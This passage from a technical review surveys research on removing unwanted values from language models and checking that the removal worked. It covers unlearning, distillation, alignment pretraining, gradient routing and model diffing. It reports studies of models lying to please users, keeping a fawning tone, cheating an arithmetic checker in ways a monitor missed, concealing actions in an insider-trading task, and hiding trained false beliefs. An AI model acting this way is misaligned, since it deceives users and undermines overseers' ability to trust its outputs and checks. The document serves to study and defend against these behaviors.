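where c is a constant. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along a strong direction, it has reversed only 2.3% along one with a hundredth of the variance.

Minor component unlearning removes the strong directions from the calculation so that training has to work through the weak ones. A test on cybersecurity questions followed Deeb and Roger's design. Llama-3.1-8B originally scored 57.6%. One existing method lowered this to 27.3%, but retraining raised it to 55.8%. Adding minor component unlearning to that method helped little, and the score after retraining was 52.0%. With an earlier technique instead, which filters the strong directions out of each weight update, the score was 37.2%. With both, it was 31.6%, not far above guessing. General knowledge hardly changed.

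Other teams train against a simulated attacker. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), small changes to the weights can undo NPO's unlearning, so these methods look for the most damaging small change and train the model to withstand it. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) also combines NPO with a hardening method. Relearning from 60 examples raised the plain NPO model's accuracy on biosecurity questions from 26% to 63%, while the hardened version scored 36% after relearning. These defenses make recovery harder under the retraining that the researchers tried, but this doesn't show that the information is absent, as Deeb and Roger's definition requires.

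### Copying a model's outputs into a fresh network

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model to match the outputs of one that never learned a capability would remove that capability. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and a second model, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on both languages until almost no difference remained. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean. But when they retrained both models on Korean text, it learned Korean much faster than the oracle did.

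A third model started from random weights and learned to match the same outputs. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Both students trained on the same outputs, so the residue must have been in the weights the bilingual model started with. The results were similar when the forgotten skill was multiplication and division.

A developer normally has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues also made teachers with ordinary unlearning methods. Training a fresh network to copy the teacher's outputs again made relearning much slower, in some cases almost as slow as for a model that had never seen the material. The method worked less well when the teacher was poor. In the arithmetic experiment, a teacher made with RMU kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, and its student was less resistant to relearning than the other students.

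The drawback is the cost of training a new network. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model's weights partially and then repair them by copying its earlier outputs:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its size, and α ranges from 0, which leaves the old weights unchanged, toward 1, which discards them. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model as resistant as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. If that ratio held for the largest Olmo 3 model, whose pretraining took about 47 days, the repair would take four to five weeks. This estimate is rough because the experiments used far smaller models.

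For values, copying into a completely fresh network has an advantage over further fine-tuning because the student network never receives the faulty weights. The version that takes less compute keeps part of those weights. In both versions, the student network learns whatever the teacher does on the texts used for copying. If the teacher still flatters students who mention years of work, and the texts include such messages, the student network will learn to flatter them too.

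### Unlearning deception while keeping the facts

Unlearning can simply remove a fact or skill, but many unwanted behaviors depend on knowledge that the model should keep. For example, a model that stops telling users what they want to hear still needs to know the truth. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) therefore tried to remove the connection between a situation and a behavior.

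They asked each question in two contexts. In the neutral context, c⁻, the model saw the question alone or with an ordinary system prompt. In the pressured context, c⁺, the system prompt gave it a reason to lie. Most of the pressured prompts told the model that its main goal was to keep the user happy by agreeing, and the user then suggested a wrong answer. For example, one question was which Australian town the Japanese bombed in February 1942. In the neutral context, the model correctly answered Darwin. When the user guessed Sydney in the pressured context, the model told them they were absolutely correct. Other pressured prompts gave the model a role, such as a company's public relations representative.

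The forget set included only pairs in which the model gave a truthful answer in the neutral context and contradicted it under pressure. This left 1,359 pairs for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 2,760 for QwQ-32B, two models with 32 billion weights that write out their reasoning before answering. Each training run used 500 of these pairs.

No retrained model was available to serve as the standard, so Tang and Khanna used the original model's neutral behavior:

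p_θ(y | x, c⁺) = p₀(y | x, c⁻)

Here p₀ is the original model and p_θ the changed one. The direct way to reach this goal is counterfactual distillation, which trains the model to give its own neutral answers under pressure. This reverses the usual aim of context distillation, because the model learns to behave as if a prompt were absent. The paper's method, PACT, modifies those training answers. The table compares both methods with NPO on questions outside the training set, and each cell gives the DeepSeek model's result and then QwQ's.

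| | Original | NPO | Counterfactual distillation | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a deceptive answer under pressure | 50.4% / 66.6% | 25.0% / 2.5% | 2.5% / 0.7% | 2.5% / 1.0% |
| Secrets kept, out of 30 | 28 / 27 | 25 / 18 | 2 / 2 | 25 / 28 |
| Harmless system-prompt instructions followed | 82.4% / 94.2% | 82.6% / 96.6% | 54.8% / 74.8% | 81.4% / 93.6% |
| Written reasoning that mentions the user | 91.1% / 99.8% | 76% / 99.9% | 14% / 34% | 97.8% / 99.4% |

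NPO left half of the deception in the DeepSeek model. It did better on QwQ, but mostly by shifting the model to a related behavior. In 20 of the 25 answers that the researchers checked, QwQ dropped the false claim but kept the fawning tone, telling one user that their intuition was "so close" to the truth. This is to be expected, because NPO's loss doesn't specify what should replace the unwanted behavior.

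### Context blindness

Counterfactual distillation removed nearly all the deception, but afterward the models often ignored their instructions. When a system prompt asked them to keep a surprise party secret, they often revealed it. QwQ's compliance with an instruction to avoid commas fell from 100% to 20%. Tang and Khanna call this context blindness. The training answers came from a context without any pressure, so their reasoning never mentioned pressure, and the models learned to reason as if the system prompt weren't there.

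Standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge did not detect any damage because their questions come without a system prompt. A developer who checked only deception and general ability would have concluded that the removal had worked.

PACT begins the reasoning in each training answer with a short note in which the model acknowledges the pressure and decides to answer on the merits. It also mixes in the original model's replies to harmless system prompts, including some with secrets to keep. Both changes were necessary. The note alone got the models to mention the user again but not to keep secrets, while the harmless examples alone did roughly the opposite.

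After PACT, models that didn't know an answer agreed with a user's correct suggestion 25% to 30% of the time, down from about 81%. Tang and Khanna regard this as a change of policy, since a model that doesn't know the answer can't tell a correct suggestion from a false one. But it is still a difference from the earlier system, so in a rollback someone would have to decide whether to accept it.

### How quickly the deception returned

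Ten training steps, each on one deceptive example, undid most of the removal. An automatic check flagged 63.1% of test questions for the original DeepSeek model and 71.1% for the original QwQ. PACT lowered these rates to 6.8% and 2.9%, but ten steps on examples from the forget set raised them to 78.6% and 59.3%, leaving the DeepSeek model worse than it began. Ten examples based on questions outside the training set had a similar effect, so bringing the deception back doesn't require the forget set.

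It's harder to tell how much of this was the old behavior returning and how much was new learning. Any capable model can learn to agree with people, and even a single prompt can make it do so. Tang and Khanna gave the original models the same kind of training and looked at questions those models had previously answered truthfully. The models gave in on 31% and 44% of these, well below the rates for the models that had unlearned deception. This suggests that a residue of the old behavior sped up relearning. But these were the questions on which the original models were hardest to sway, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference. A model that had never given in to such pressure would be a better control, but none was available.

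Ordinary training did not bring the deception back. After 100 steps of training on honest answers to related questions, the flagged rates for counterfactual distillation had risen only from 4.9% to 5.8% and from 1.1% to 2.2%.

Adding training against a simulated attacker to counterfactual distillation made the removal more durable. Ten deceptive examples then raised the rates to only 10.7% and 4.0%. The protection failed on QwQ after 25 examples, and stronger retraining overcame it on both models. The attacker training also worsened context blindness, and the models' reasoning then mentioned the user in at most 7% of cases. Tang and Khanna haven't yet combined this training with PACT.

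### Is toxicity easier to remove?

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) had more lasting success with toxic language in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*. Their method, REPO, uses pairs of texts that begin with the same prompt, one with a toxic continuation and one with a harmless continuation. A small added network is trained to classify the text as toxic or harmless from the model's internal activity at each token. The model is trained to make its internal activity for the two kinds of text indistinguishable, while a penalty keeps its behavior on harmless text close to the original.

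The table shows average toxicity for GPT-2 Medium on prompts outside the training data. The score, from 0 to 1, is an automated estimate of how likely a reader is to find the text toxic. The original model scored 0.513.

| Method | After unlearning | After retraining on 10 toxic examples | Share of the reduction lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 29% |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 46% |
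| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 52% |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 67% |

With Gemma 2B, a somewhat larger model, REPO lost only about 15% of its reduction. Training on 1,000 harmless examples had almost no effect on that reduction in either model.

These losses are much smaller than those in the deception study, but the two are hard to compare. GPT-2 and Gemma 2B are far smaller than a 32-billion-weight reasoning model, and REPO left GPT-2 with about 40% of its original toxicity, so there was less toxicity to restore. The behaviors also differ in how much they overlap with useful ones. A chat assistant rarely needs to write abuse, so a developer can try to erase the internal features that produce it. But agreement is often right, and keeping a secret or playing a liar in a story requires some of the same abilities as deception.

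Erasing features could make a model worse at some useful tasks. A model that no longer distinguishes toxic from harmless text internally might be worse at moderating a forum. The study's test of general knowledge showed no loss, but it wouldn't detect a decline in moderation ability.

### Does shallow removal matter behind an interface?

Only someone who can change the weights can make a model relearn a removed behavior. A company that offers its model only through a website or app can argue that its users can't do this, so shallow removal is enough as long as the behavior doesn't return.

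Some evidence suggests that unlearning resists prompts better than it resists retraining. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) found relearning much more effective than attacks through prompts. When Xu and colleagues tried to recover forgotten texts by rewording prompts, adding a known jailbreak, or supplying five examples, accuracy stayed below 0.1%, while retraining restored it to 78%. But that model was too damaged to answer most prompts, so their failure is weak evidence about a working product. The deception study is more relevant. After counterfactual distillation, QwQ gave in to three rounds of user pushback 3.0% of the time, down from 76.6%.

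The reply doesn't cover every way the weights can change. As Yang and colleagues note, some companies let customers fine-tune their models through an interface, and a customer's data might include a few flattering answers by accident. The company itself also trains the model again. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal rewarded agreeable answers in April 2025, and a similar signal in a later update could supply far more than ten examples of the behavior that an earlier team removed. The company could repeat the unlearning after each update, but Xu and colleagues found that damage can accumulate over repeated rounds. If the company publishes the weights, the reply no longer applies.

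Shallow removal may well be good enough for a company that keeps control of its weights and tests every update. The more immediate problem for such a company is behavior that remains after unlearning, because users can encounter it without retraining the model. Counterfactual distillation nearly eliminated the kind of agreement that made up most of its training data, but it reduced lying by models playing a role by only about half, from 35% to 18% for the DeepSeek model and from 44% to 21% for QwQ. It did not reduce concealment in a simulated insider-trading task.

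## Can values learned in pretraining be removed later?

A developer can undo fine-tuning by returning to the checkpoint saved just before it. If a model learned a tendency in pretraining, the only checkpoint without it may be from so early in training that the model can't yet write a sentence. The exact remedy is to repeat pretraining without the text that taught the tendency. Because this is expensive, researchers have looked for ways to prepare for removal before or during training, but they have tested these mostly on removing knowledge rather than values.

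### Why there is rarely a checkpoint to restore

Suppose 1% of a model's pretraining text encourages flattery, and this text is spread evenly through the data. A checkpoint from a tenth of the way through training has been trained on a tenth of that text and a tenth of everything else. Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint therefore weakens both the model's tendency to flatter and its general ability.

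The developer would also struggle to identify which text to leave out, because flattery appears in novels, letters and product reviews, and any one of these probably has a tiny effect. Later stages of training adjust the pretrained weights, and even reward models inherit biases from those weights, so a developer who pretrains again has to repeat the later stages too.

Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs for several released models, including GPT-4.5. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's data up to July 2026 to estimate that the most expensive single run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. An older Epoch forecast had the largest runs costing more than $1 billion by 2027. A second run would avoid most of the research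 costs. OpenAI's final runs used only about a tenth of its research computing in 2024, and a developer repeating a known recipe could skip many of the experiments that used the rest.

The influence of text is easier to remove if the text appears late in pretraining. Many developers end pretraining with a shorter stage on selected text, called midtraining. If the unwanted text appeared only in that stage, the developer can return to the checkpoint from just before it, which is already a capable model, and repeat only the training that came after.

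### What models learn from reading about AI

Most pretraining datasets include science fiction about murderous computers and essays on how AI might deceive people. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text makes a model behave worse. The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained them on another 50 billion, changing only the text about AI. Each model cost about $35,000 to train, which is why such experiments use small models.

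The team trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out documents that mentioned AI or described other intelligent machines behaving badly, about 9% of the pretraining data. They trained other models on the ordinary text plus invented documents, such as news articles and film summaries, in which an AI faced a dangerous choice and behaved either well or badly. The invented documents made up about 1% of the training text. In a later variant, these documents appeared only in an extra billion tokens at the end.

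The team then gave every model the same post-training, with about 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference training. The test had 4,174 questions on subjects such as deception and avoiding shutdown, and each question had one good and one harmful option. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of these questions but not in the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful option.

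| Text about AI in pretraining | Covered questions, before post-training | Covered questions, after | Other questions, before | Other questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 33.5% | 39.6% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 27.7% | 21.7% | 23.1% |
| Good AI documents throughout | 9.2% | 9.3% | 5.9% | 7.1% |
| Bad AI documents throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% | 40.1% | 14.5% |
| Good AI documents at the end | 0.9% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 8.7% |
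| Bad AI documents at the end | 73.5% | 42.6% | 67.9% | 38.1% |

On the covered questions, the gap between the model trained on ordinary text and the one trained on good documents throughout shrank from about 36 percentage points before post-training to 24 after it, so roughly two-thirds of the gap remained. The "before" and "after" columns are not strictly comparable, because the tests after post-training used a system prompt that called the model helpful, honest and harmless, but the differences within each column are large.

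Surprisingly, the model trained on bad documents throughout pretraining ended up choosing the harmful option less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in post-training. They trained only one model of each kind, so some of the difference could be due to chance. Bad documents at the end of pretraining did lasting damage, but restoring an earlier checkpoint would work well in that case.

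Most of the post-training data taught general skills such as chat, mathematics and programming. The smaller share of safety examples dealt largely with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than the deception and power-seeking in the test. The experiment therefore shows that these tendencies can persist through ordinary post-training, but not that they would persist through training aimed at removing them. Post-training did remove most of the differences between the models on a separate personality test.

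Tice and colleagues also trained the finished models on a further 1.9 million exchanges, mainly programming and multiple-choice questions. The models' rates of harmful choices generally stayed where post-training had left them. This is evidence against the pull toward pretrained behavior that Ji and colleagues call elasticity, at least under this kind of training.

These findings also bear on Mowshowitz's concern that text about a withdrawn constitution will persist in later training data. The concern is reasonable because training on descriptions of AI behavior can change how a model behaves. But the invented documents totaled billions of tokens when spread throughout training and about 500 million when added at the end. One company's constitution and the commentary on it would probably make up a much smaller share of the training data.

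### Does the effect last in larger models?

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the same invented documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. After pretraining, one version was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on the same number about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning.

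On the multiple-choice questions from the earlier study, the three versions ranked as expected, though the differences were smaller than in that study. The effect faded on less similar tests. In chat, the versions trained on documents about good AI and about bad AI scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. On one chat test, the version trained on documents about bad AI behaved better than the one trained on documents about good AI. The three versions didn't differ significantly in their average results on tasks where they worked as agents.

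OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may simply have drawn the model's attention to the subject of AI safety. If so, the situations in the text mattered less than the multiple-choice results implied. But the experiment added the documents after pretraining, so it can't rule out a stronger effect from training on such text throughout pretraining. It also left out safety training, which could have strengthened or weakened the effect.

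A value taught through documents late in pretraining can also fade without anyone trying to remove it. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 invented documents that linked AI with compassion for animals. This model scored 77% on a 26-question test about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. After both models trained on 5,000 unrelated instruction-following examples, the first model had lost its advantage. The original comparison was uneven because the documents contained about 27 times as many training tokens as the answers.

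### Values taught from the start

The strongest evidence that early values are hard to remove comes from an attempt to instill good ones. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wrote a constitution and had another model comment on pretraining documents from the constitution's point of view. They inserted these comments, which were short and written in the first person as if by an assistant reacting to the text, into about 10% of the documents.

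One model with 3 billion weights was trained on the comments throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining, while a second was trained on them only during midtraining. Both were then trained to chat on the same 300,000 conversations. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, the first model chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the second. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the second ranked learning and creativity highest, as did models never trained on the comments.

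Several experiments tested how much later training could change this.

- The team varied the share of safety examples in the chat training from 0% to 60%. This had little effect on the model's choices in the dilemmas, although it did affect how well the model resisted attempts to trick it into giving harmful answers.
- They removed every chat example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model trained on comments from the start still cited the removed articles 21% as often as it did after full chat training. A model that had never read the comments didn't cite them at all.
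- They trained the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. This weakened the values of every model, but those that had read the comments from the start kept their lead.

The second experiment matters most for rollback because the chat model showed behavior that it had learned in pretraining and that its fine-tuning data did not teach. If unwanted values can carry over in the same way, removing every bad example from the fine-tuning data won't be enough to get rid of them. However, the study included no attempt to train the values away, and a smaller model did not show the same effect on the dilemmas.

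Chat training also influenced how much the early values affected choices in the dilemmas. The benefit appeared only when the chat answers resembled the comments from pretraining, a condition that Minder and colleagues call persona binding. Fine-tuning in a different style might therefore hide an unwanted value, and later fine-tuning in a matching style might bring it out again.

Minder and colleagues found that an early start was essential, but in Tice and colleagues' experiment, late documents worked about as well as early ones. One likely reason for the difference is that Tice's invented documents described AIs in situations much like those in the test. Minder's dilemmas required a model to apply its values to situations it had not read about, which may take longer to learn.

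The idea of teaching preferences in pretraining is older. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared five ways of doing it and favored conditional training. A reward model scores the text, and the language model learns to predict each passage given its score:

p_θ(text | score)

When the model is in use, the developer asks it for text with a good score. Conditional training satisfied human preferences much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback, an approach the researchers describe as learning undesirable behavior and then unlearning it. The bad text still influences the model, which has learned to produce such text when given a low score. *Steerable by Design* (2026) develops conditional training further and tests whether the control holds against hostile prompts and changes to the model's internal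 activity, but not whether it holds against further fine-tuning.

### Leaving the text out in advance

If developers know before training that some text is dangerous, they can filter it out. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did this for hazardous biology, so that people who download a model's weights can't easily recover the knowledge by fine-tuning. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report that the *Deep Ignorance* filter caught 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, and it removed more than 8% of the training data. They also report that models trained on filtered data resist fine-tuning attacks better than models that unlearn the material afterward. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in a prompt.

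This protection depends on the model's ignorance. A model that never read about a virus has to learn the details from new data, which an attacker needs to have. Values are different because a model must act in some way whether or not it has read about the situation. When Tice and colleagues removed nearly all text about AI, their model still chose the harmful option in 31% of the covered questions. Minder and colleagues similarly found that a model pretrained without harmful documents ranked values much as an ordinary one did.

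An unwanted value may also be easier to restore than missing knowledge is to teach. Ten examples restored most of the deception that Tang and Khanna had removed, and a model trained on novels about liars and villains has already learned much of what it needs to deceive. Filtering out every such story would leave a model that doesn't understand deception and might be worse at recognizing it.

Filtering pretraining data might still limit how far bad behavior spreads in later training. In an artificial setting, Askin and colleagues varied the amount of one kind of harmful data in the pretraining of small models. On harder tasks, narrow harmful fine-tuning seemed to make the models misbehave in other areas only if they had seen such data in pretraining. The team considers the same experiment with natural language too expensive. Adding good text isn't a substitute for filtering, at least in the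 form Tice and colleagues tried, because it did not protect their models from emergent misalignment.

### Sharded training

In SISA, the developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions. To delete a document, the developer retrains only the model for that document's shard, starting from a checkpoint saved before the model saw the document. With 20 equal shards and frequent checkpoints, this takes on average about half a shard's training, or 2.5% of the original work.

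The saving disappears when the unwanted influence comes from many documents. If n documents fall at random into S shards, the expected share of shards that contain none of them is

(1 − 1/S)ⁿ

If the training data is split into 20 shards, with a separate model trained on each, removing one document leaves 95% of the shards untouched, but removing 100 documents leaves only 0.6% untouched on average. A value such as flattery could come from millions of documents, so the developer would have to retrain every model. Each model would also be trained on only a twentieth of the text, which is a serious handicap for a language model. Sharding is much better suited to deleting one person's records than to removing a value, and nobody seems to have tried using it to remove a value.

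### Confining material to weights that can be deleted

*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to train a single model on all the data while controlling which weights learn from which text. In ordinary training, every example can change every weight, but gradient routing blocks some of those changes depending on the kind of example.

Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. It divides the weights into a small set, θ_forget, for the material that might be deleted, and a large set, θ_retain, for everything else. The program handles labeled text in two ways:

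Text to confine: set the update to θ_retain to zero

Text to keep: set θ_forget = 0 while the model makes its prediction

Unlabeled text trains both sets normally. After training, the developer permanently sets θ_forget to zero. The second rule matters because it trains the rest of the network to work without θ_forget.

The team trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and confined its knowledge of biology to a small part of each layer. After deleting that part, they measured how much further training on biology text the model needed to predict such text as well as a model trained on the full dataset.

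| Method | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|
| Unlearning afterward with RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The masked model needed about seven times as much text as the unlearned one, which suggests that deletion had removed much more than RMU had. Part of the masked model's resistance may reflect its slightly weaker general performance, which was equivalent to training with about 5% less computation.

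The method also worked when some labels were missing. In a separate experiment with Spanish and English stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabeled. The remaining weights learned about as much Spanish from those 144 million tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, less than 1% as many. Once part of the network specializes in Spanish, unlabeled Spanish text also changes mostly that part. This would be useful for values, because no one could label every flattering sentence in a pretraining dataset.

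In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several removable modules. They trained a model with 800 million weights that kept virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code in separate modules. Deleting a module removed the knowledge nearly as well as never training on its subject, and the removal held up well under malicious fine-tuning. One training run produced a set of models that would have taken five runs with filtering. The results held for models of up to 5 billion weights.

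Pretraining on filtered text and then teaching each subject in a LoRA adapter worked about as well as the modules in the main tests, but the modules did better when half the data had no labels. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used the method in its production models and isn't sure it ever will. The researchers also haven't worked out how to train such a model to follow instructions, which every chat assistant needs.

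### Deleting a tendency to cheat

All these pretraining experiments confined a language or a subject. The closest test of something like a value comes from a later stage of training. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to confine reward hacking to an adapter they could delete.

Researchers added two adapters to Qwen3-8B, one to keep and one to discard, and left the original weights fixed. The model played an arithmetic game in which it had to return a solution and the code that checked it, so it could cheat by changing the check. An automatic monitor caught one kind of cheating and missed two others. When the monitor flagged an answer, training on that answer updated only the disposable adapter. The model also practiced honest programming problems with only the adapter to be kept switched on.

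Penalizing the flagged answers instead taught the model to cheat in a way the monitor missed, which it did on about 26% of problems. With routing, the model cheated on up to 38% of problems during training, but deleting the disposable adapter cut all kinds of cheating to nearly zero. The remaining model's solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's on a version of the game where cheating was impossible. When the team trained both adapters on every answer and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so the routing was essential.

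This shows that a developer can confine an unwanted tendency as it forms and then remove it while keeping a useful skill. But the disposable adapter contains only what the model learned after Ward and colleagues added it. Any tendency to cheat that came from pretraining would be in the fixed weights, so deleting the adapter would not remove it.

To confine a value to a removable module during pretraining, the developer would have to choose the value in advance and recognize enough of the text that teaches it. The first-person comments in Minder and colleagues' experiment would be a good place to start, because the developer writes them and knows where they are. If only the removable module learned from these comments, the developer could later delete it and test whether the model still has the values. Ordinary novels and letters that teach a value also teach the model what people are like,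 so deleting what it learned from them could remove much more than the value.

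## Can comparing two models' internals show that a rollback is complete?

After retraining or unlearning, a model can pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a prompt contains a particular cue. Model diffing, which compares the weights, internal activity or output probabilities of two related models, might catch what those tests miss. A rollback involves the original model, the faulty version and the repaired version. The developer needs to find what still differs between the original and the repaired version, then work out whether the difference can affect behavior. Current methods are often good at revealing what a narrow fine-tune was about, but much worse at showing that nothing remains of it.

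### Why the distance between weights is not enough

If two files of weights are identical, the developer has restored the weights exactly and needs no further comparison. A nonzero distance between them is hard to interpret. In the two-weight model of the writing school's assistant, the original weights were (0, 0) and the corrected ones were (0, 0.5), a distance of 0.5. Weights of (0.5, 0) are just as far from the original, but a model with those weights flatters every student who makes a plain request, which the corrected model never does.

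In a large network, very different weights can also compute exactly the same thing. Suppose a layer has two hidden units, which are intermediate values that the network calculates from its input x:

y = c · f(ax) + d · f(bx)

Exchanging a with b and c with d can change all four weights without changing y. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) shuffled and rescaled the hidden units of a whole language model in this way. Its outputs did not change, but the shuffling obscured the real differences between its weights and the original's. Ordinary corrective training is unlikely to shuffle units like this, but training a new network to copy a model's outputs produces weights that don't correspond to the original's at all.

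A more useful measure is how much of the faulty update remains. Let θ₀, θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of the original, faulty and repaired models:

remaining share = (θ₂ − θ₀) · (θ₁ − θ₀) / ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖²

The remaining share is 1 before any repair and 0 after exact restoration. For the school's corrected assistant it is 0.5, so it detects a residue that tests on plain requests missed. But a share of 0 doesn't prove that the residue is gone. If the school had overcorrected by training the assistant to be harsh on plain requests, with a target of −0.5, the weights would have ended at (−0.5, 0.5). The remaining share would then be 0, but the assistant would still flatter a student who mentioned years of work without asking for comments.

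### Reading a difference in internal activity

Comparing internal activity avoids some of these problems, because it shows what the weights do with a particular text. Both models must receive the same input. Researchers often compare a pretrained model reading plain text with a chat model reading the same text in a chat format, and *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) points out that this mixes the effects of training and format. A developer checking a rollback can avoid this by giving the original and repaired chat models the same format and system prompt.

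Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a method called the Activation Difference Lens. It has four steps:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary web texts, and record the activity in the middle layer.
2. Subtract the original's activity from the fine-tuned model's, and average the difference over all the texts at each of the five positions.
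3. Translate the average difference into words. One way is to insert it into a model that is reading a prompt in which each word is followed by a copy of itself, and see which word the model produces next.
4. Add the difference to the fine-tuned model's activity while it answers unrelated questions, which is called steering, and read the answers.

One of the models was a Qwen model that had learned from lists of numbers to prefer cats, as in the subliminal learning experiments. The difference translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers used this difference to steer the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

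To measure how much this helps an investigator, the researchers gave the results to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. They tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had become misaligned after training on bad advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one was the cat model. A grader scored the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5.

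| What the agent could use | Found the general subject (2 or more) | Found specific details (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Activity differences, plus 5 prompts to both models | 91% | 30% |
| Activity differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts to both models, without the differences | 39% | 1% |

The traces were still detectable when the comparison included other training. The researchers took five false-fact fine-tunes of each of two chat models and compared each one with the pretrained model instead of the chat model it came from. The difference then included all of the chat training, but the agent did about as well. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to know whether a bad fine-tune is still visible after further training.

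### Why traces fade in mixed data

The traces seem to be clear because the training data was so uniform. If every document is about baking, a model can predict them better by always assigning higher probability to baking-related words, even at the start of an unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the fine-tuned model's activity along the trace with the original model's activity. This worsened predictions of the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested. It improved predictions of ordinary web text in two of them, which suggests that the trace was a form of overfitting.

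They then mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data. With 40,000 false-fact documents, adding just 4,000 web texts made the traces much weaker. With 40,000 web texts, the agent's average score was never above 2. The added text also made the Llama model absorb the false facts less fully, but this effect was considerably smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models. A model can therefore keep much of what it was taught even when the readable trace weakens.

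Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace. The training behind OpenAI's flattery and goblin problems was probably more like that than like training on 40,000 documents about one subject. Dubiński and colleagues found that mixing insecure code with harmless conversations hid misalignment from ordinary questions. The same mixing could also weaken the internal trace, so both kinds of check might miss the problem.

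### Comparing output probabilities

A method that looks only at outputs copes better with mixed data. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores, called logits, that two models give to every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. For a token v after a text x, the difference is

Δᵥ(x) = logit_new(v | x) − logit_old(v | x)

They run both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 positions. At each position they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then rank all tokens by how many of these lists include them. A model fine-tuned on baking may give "cake" a small boost even in a text about football. That boost may be far too small for the word ever to appear in an answer, but such boosts add up over thousands of positions.

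Kocher and colleagues tested this on models trained with up to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text. Diff Mining found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every ratio, and an agent that used those words described the fine-tuning more accurately.

They also tried it on a Llama model with 70 billion weights that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The most boosted tokens included words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. "Chocolate", for instance, matched a belief that reward models favor recipes containing chocolate. Some matches were looser, and words such as "math" and "Tech" would mean little to an investigator without a list of the beliefs.

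The choice of text affected the results. Words for colors appeared when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text, and they matched a belief about answers written in Spanish. So behavior that depends on a context may be detectable only in text similar to that context. A developer checking a rollback should include text that resembles the bad training data as well as ordinary web pages.

Comparing a repaired model with the original is also difficult because both the fault and the repair changed it. A version of Diff Mining that groups tokens by how often they rise together might help separate their effects. On a model trained on false facts about baking and code comments, it produced one group of baking words, another of coding words, and a third of capitalized fragments from headings in the training documents.

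### Features that two models share

A crosscoder finds features as a sparse autoencoder does, but for two models together. It describes their activity on a text with one short list of active features, z, and then rebuilds each model's activity with a separate decoder:

ĥ_old = D_old z

ĥ_new = D_new z

Each feature i has a vector dᵢ in each decoder, and the vector's length shows how strongly that model uses the feature. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, describe the usual way to compare the two lengths:

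Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ,old‖ / ( ‖dᵢ,old‖ + ‖dᵢ,new‖ )

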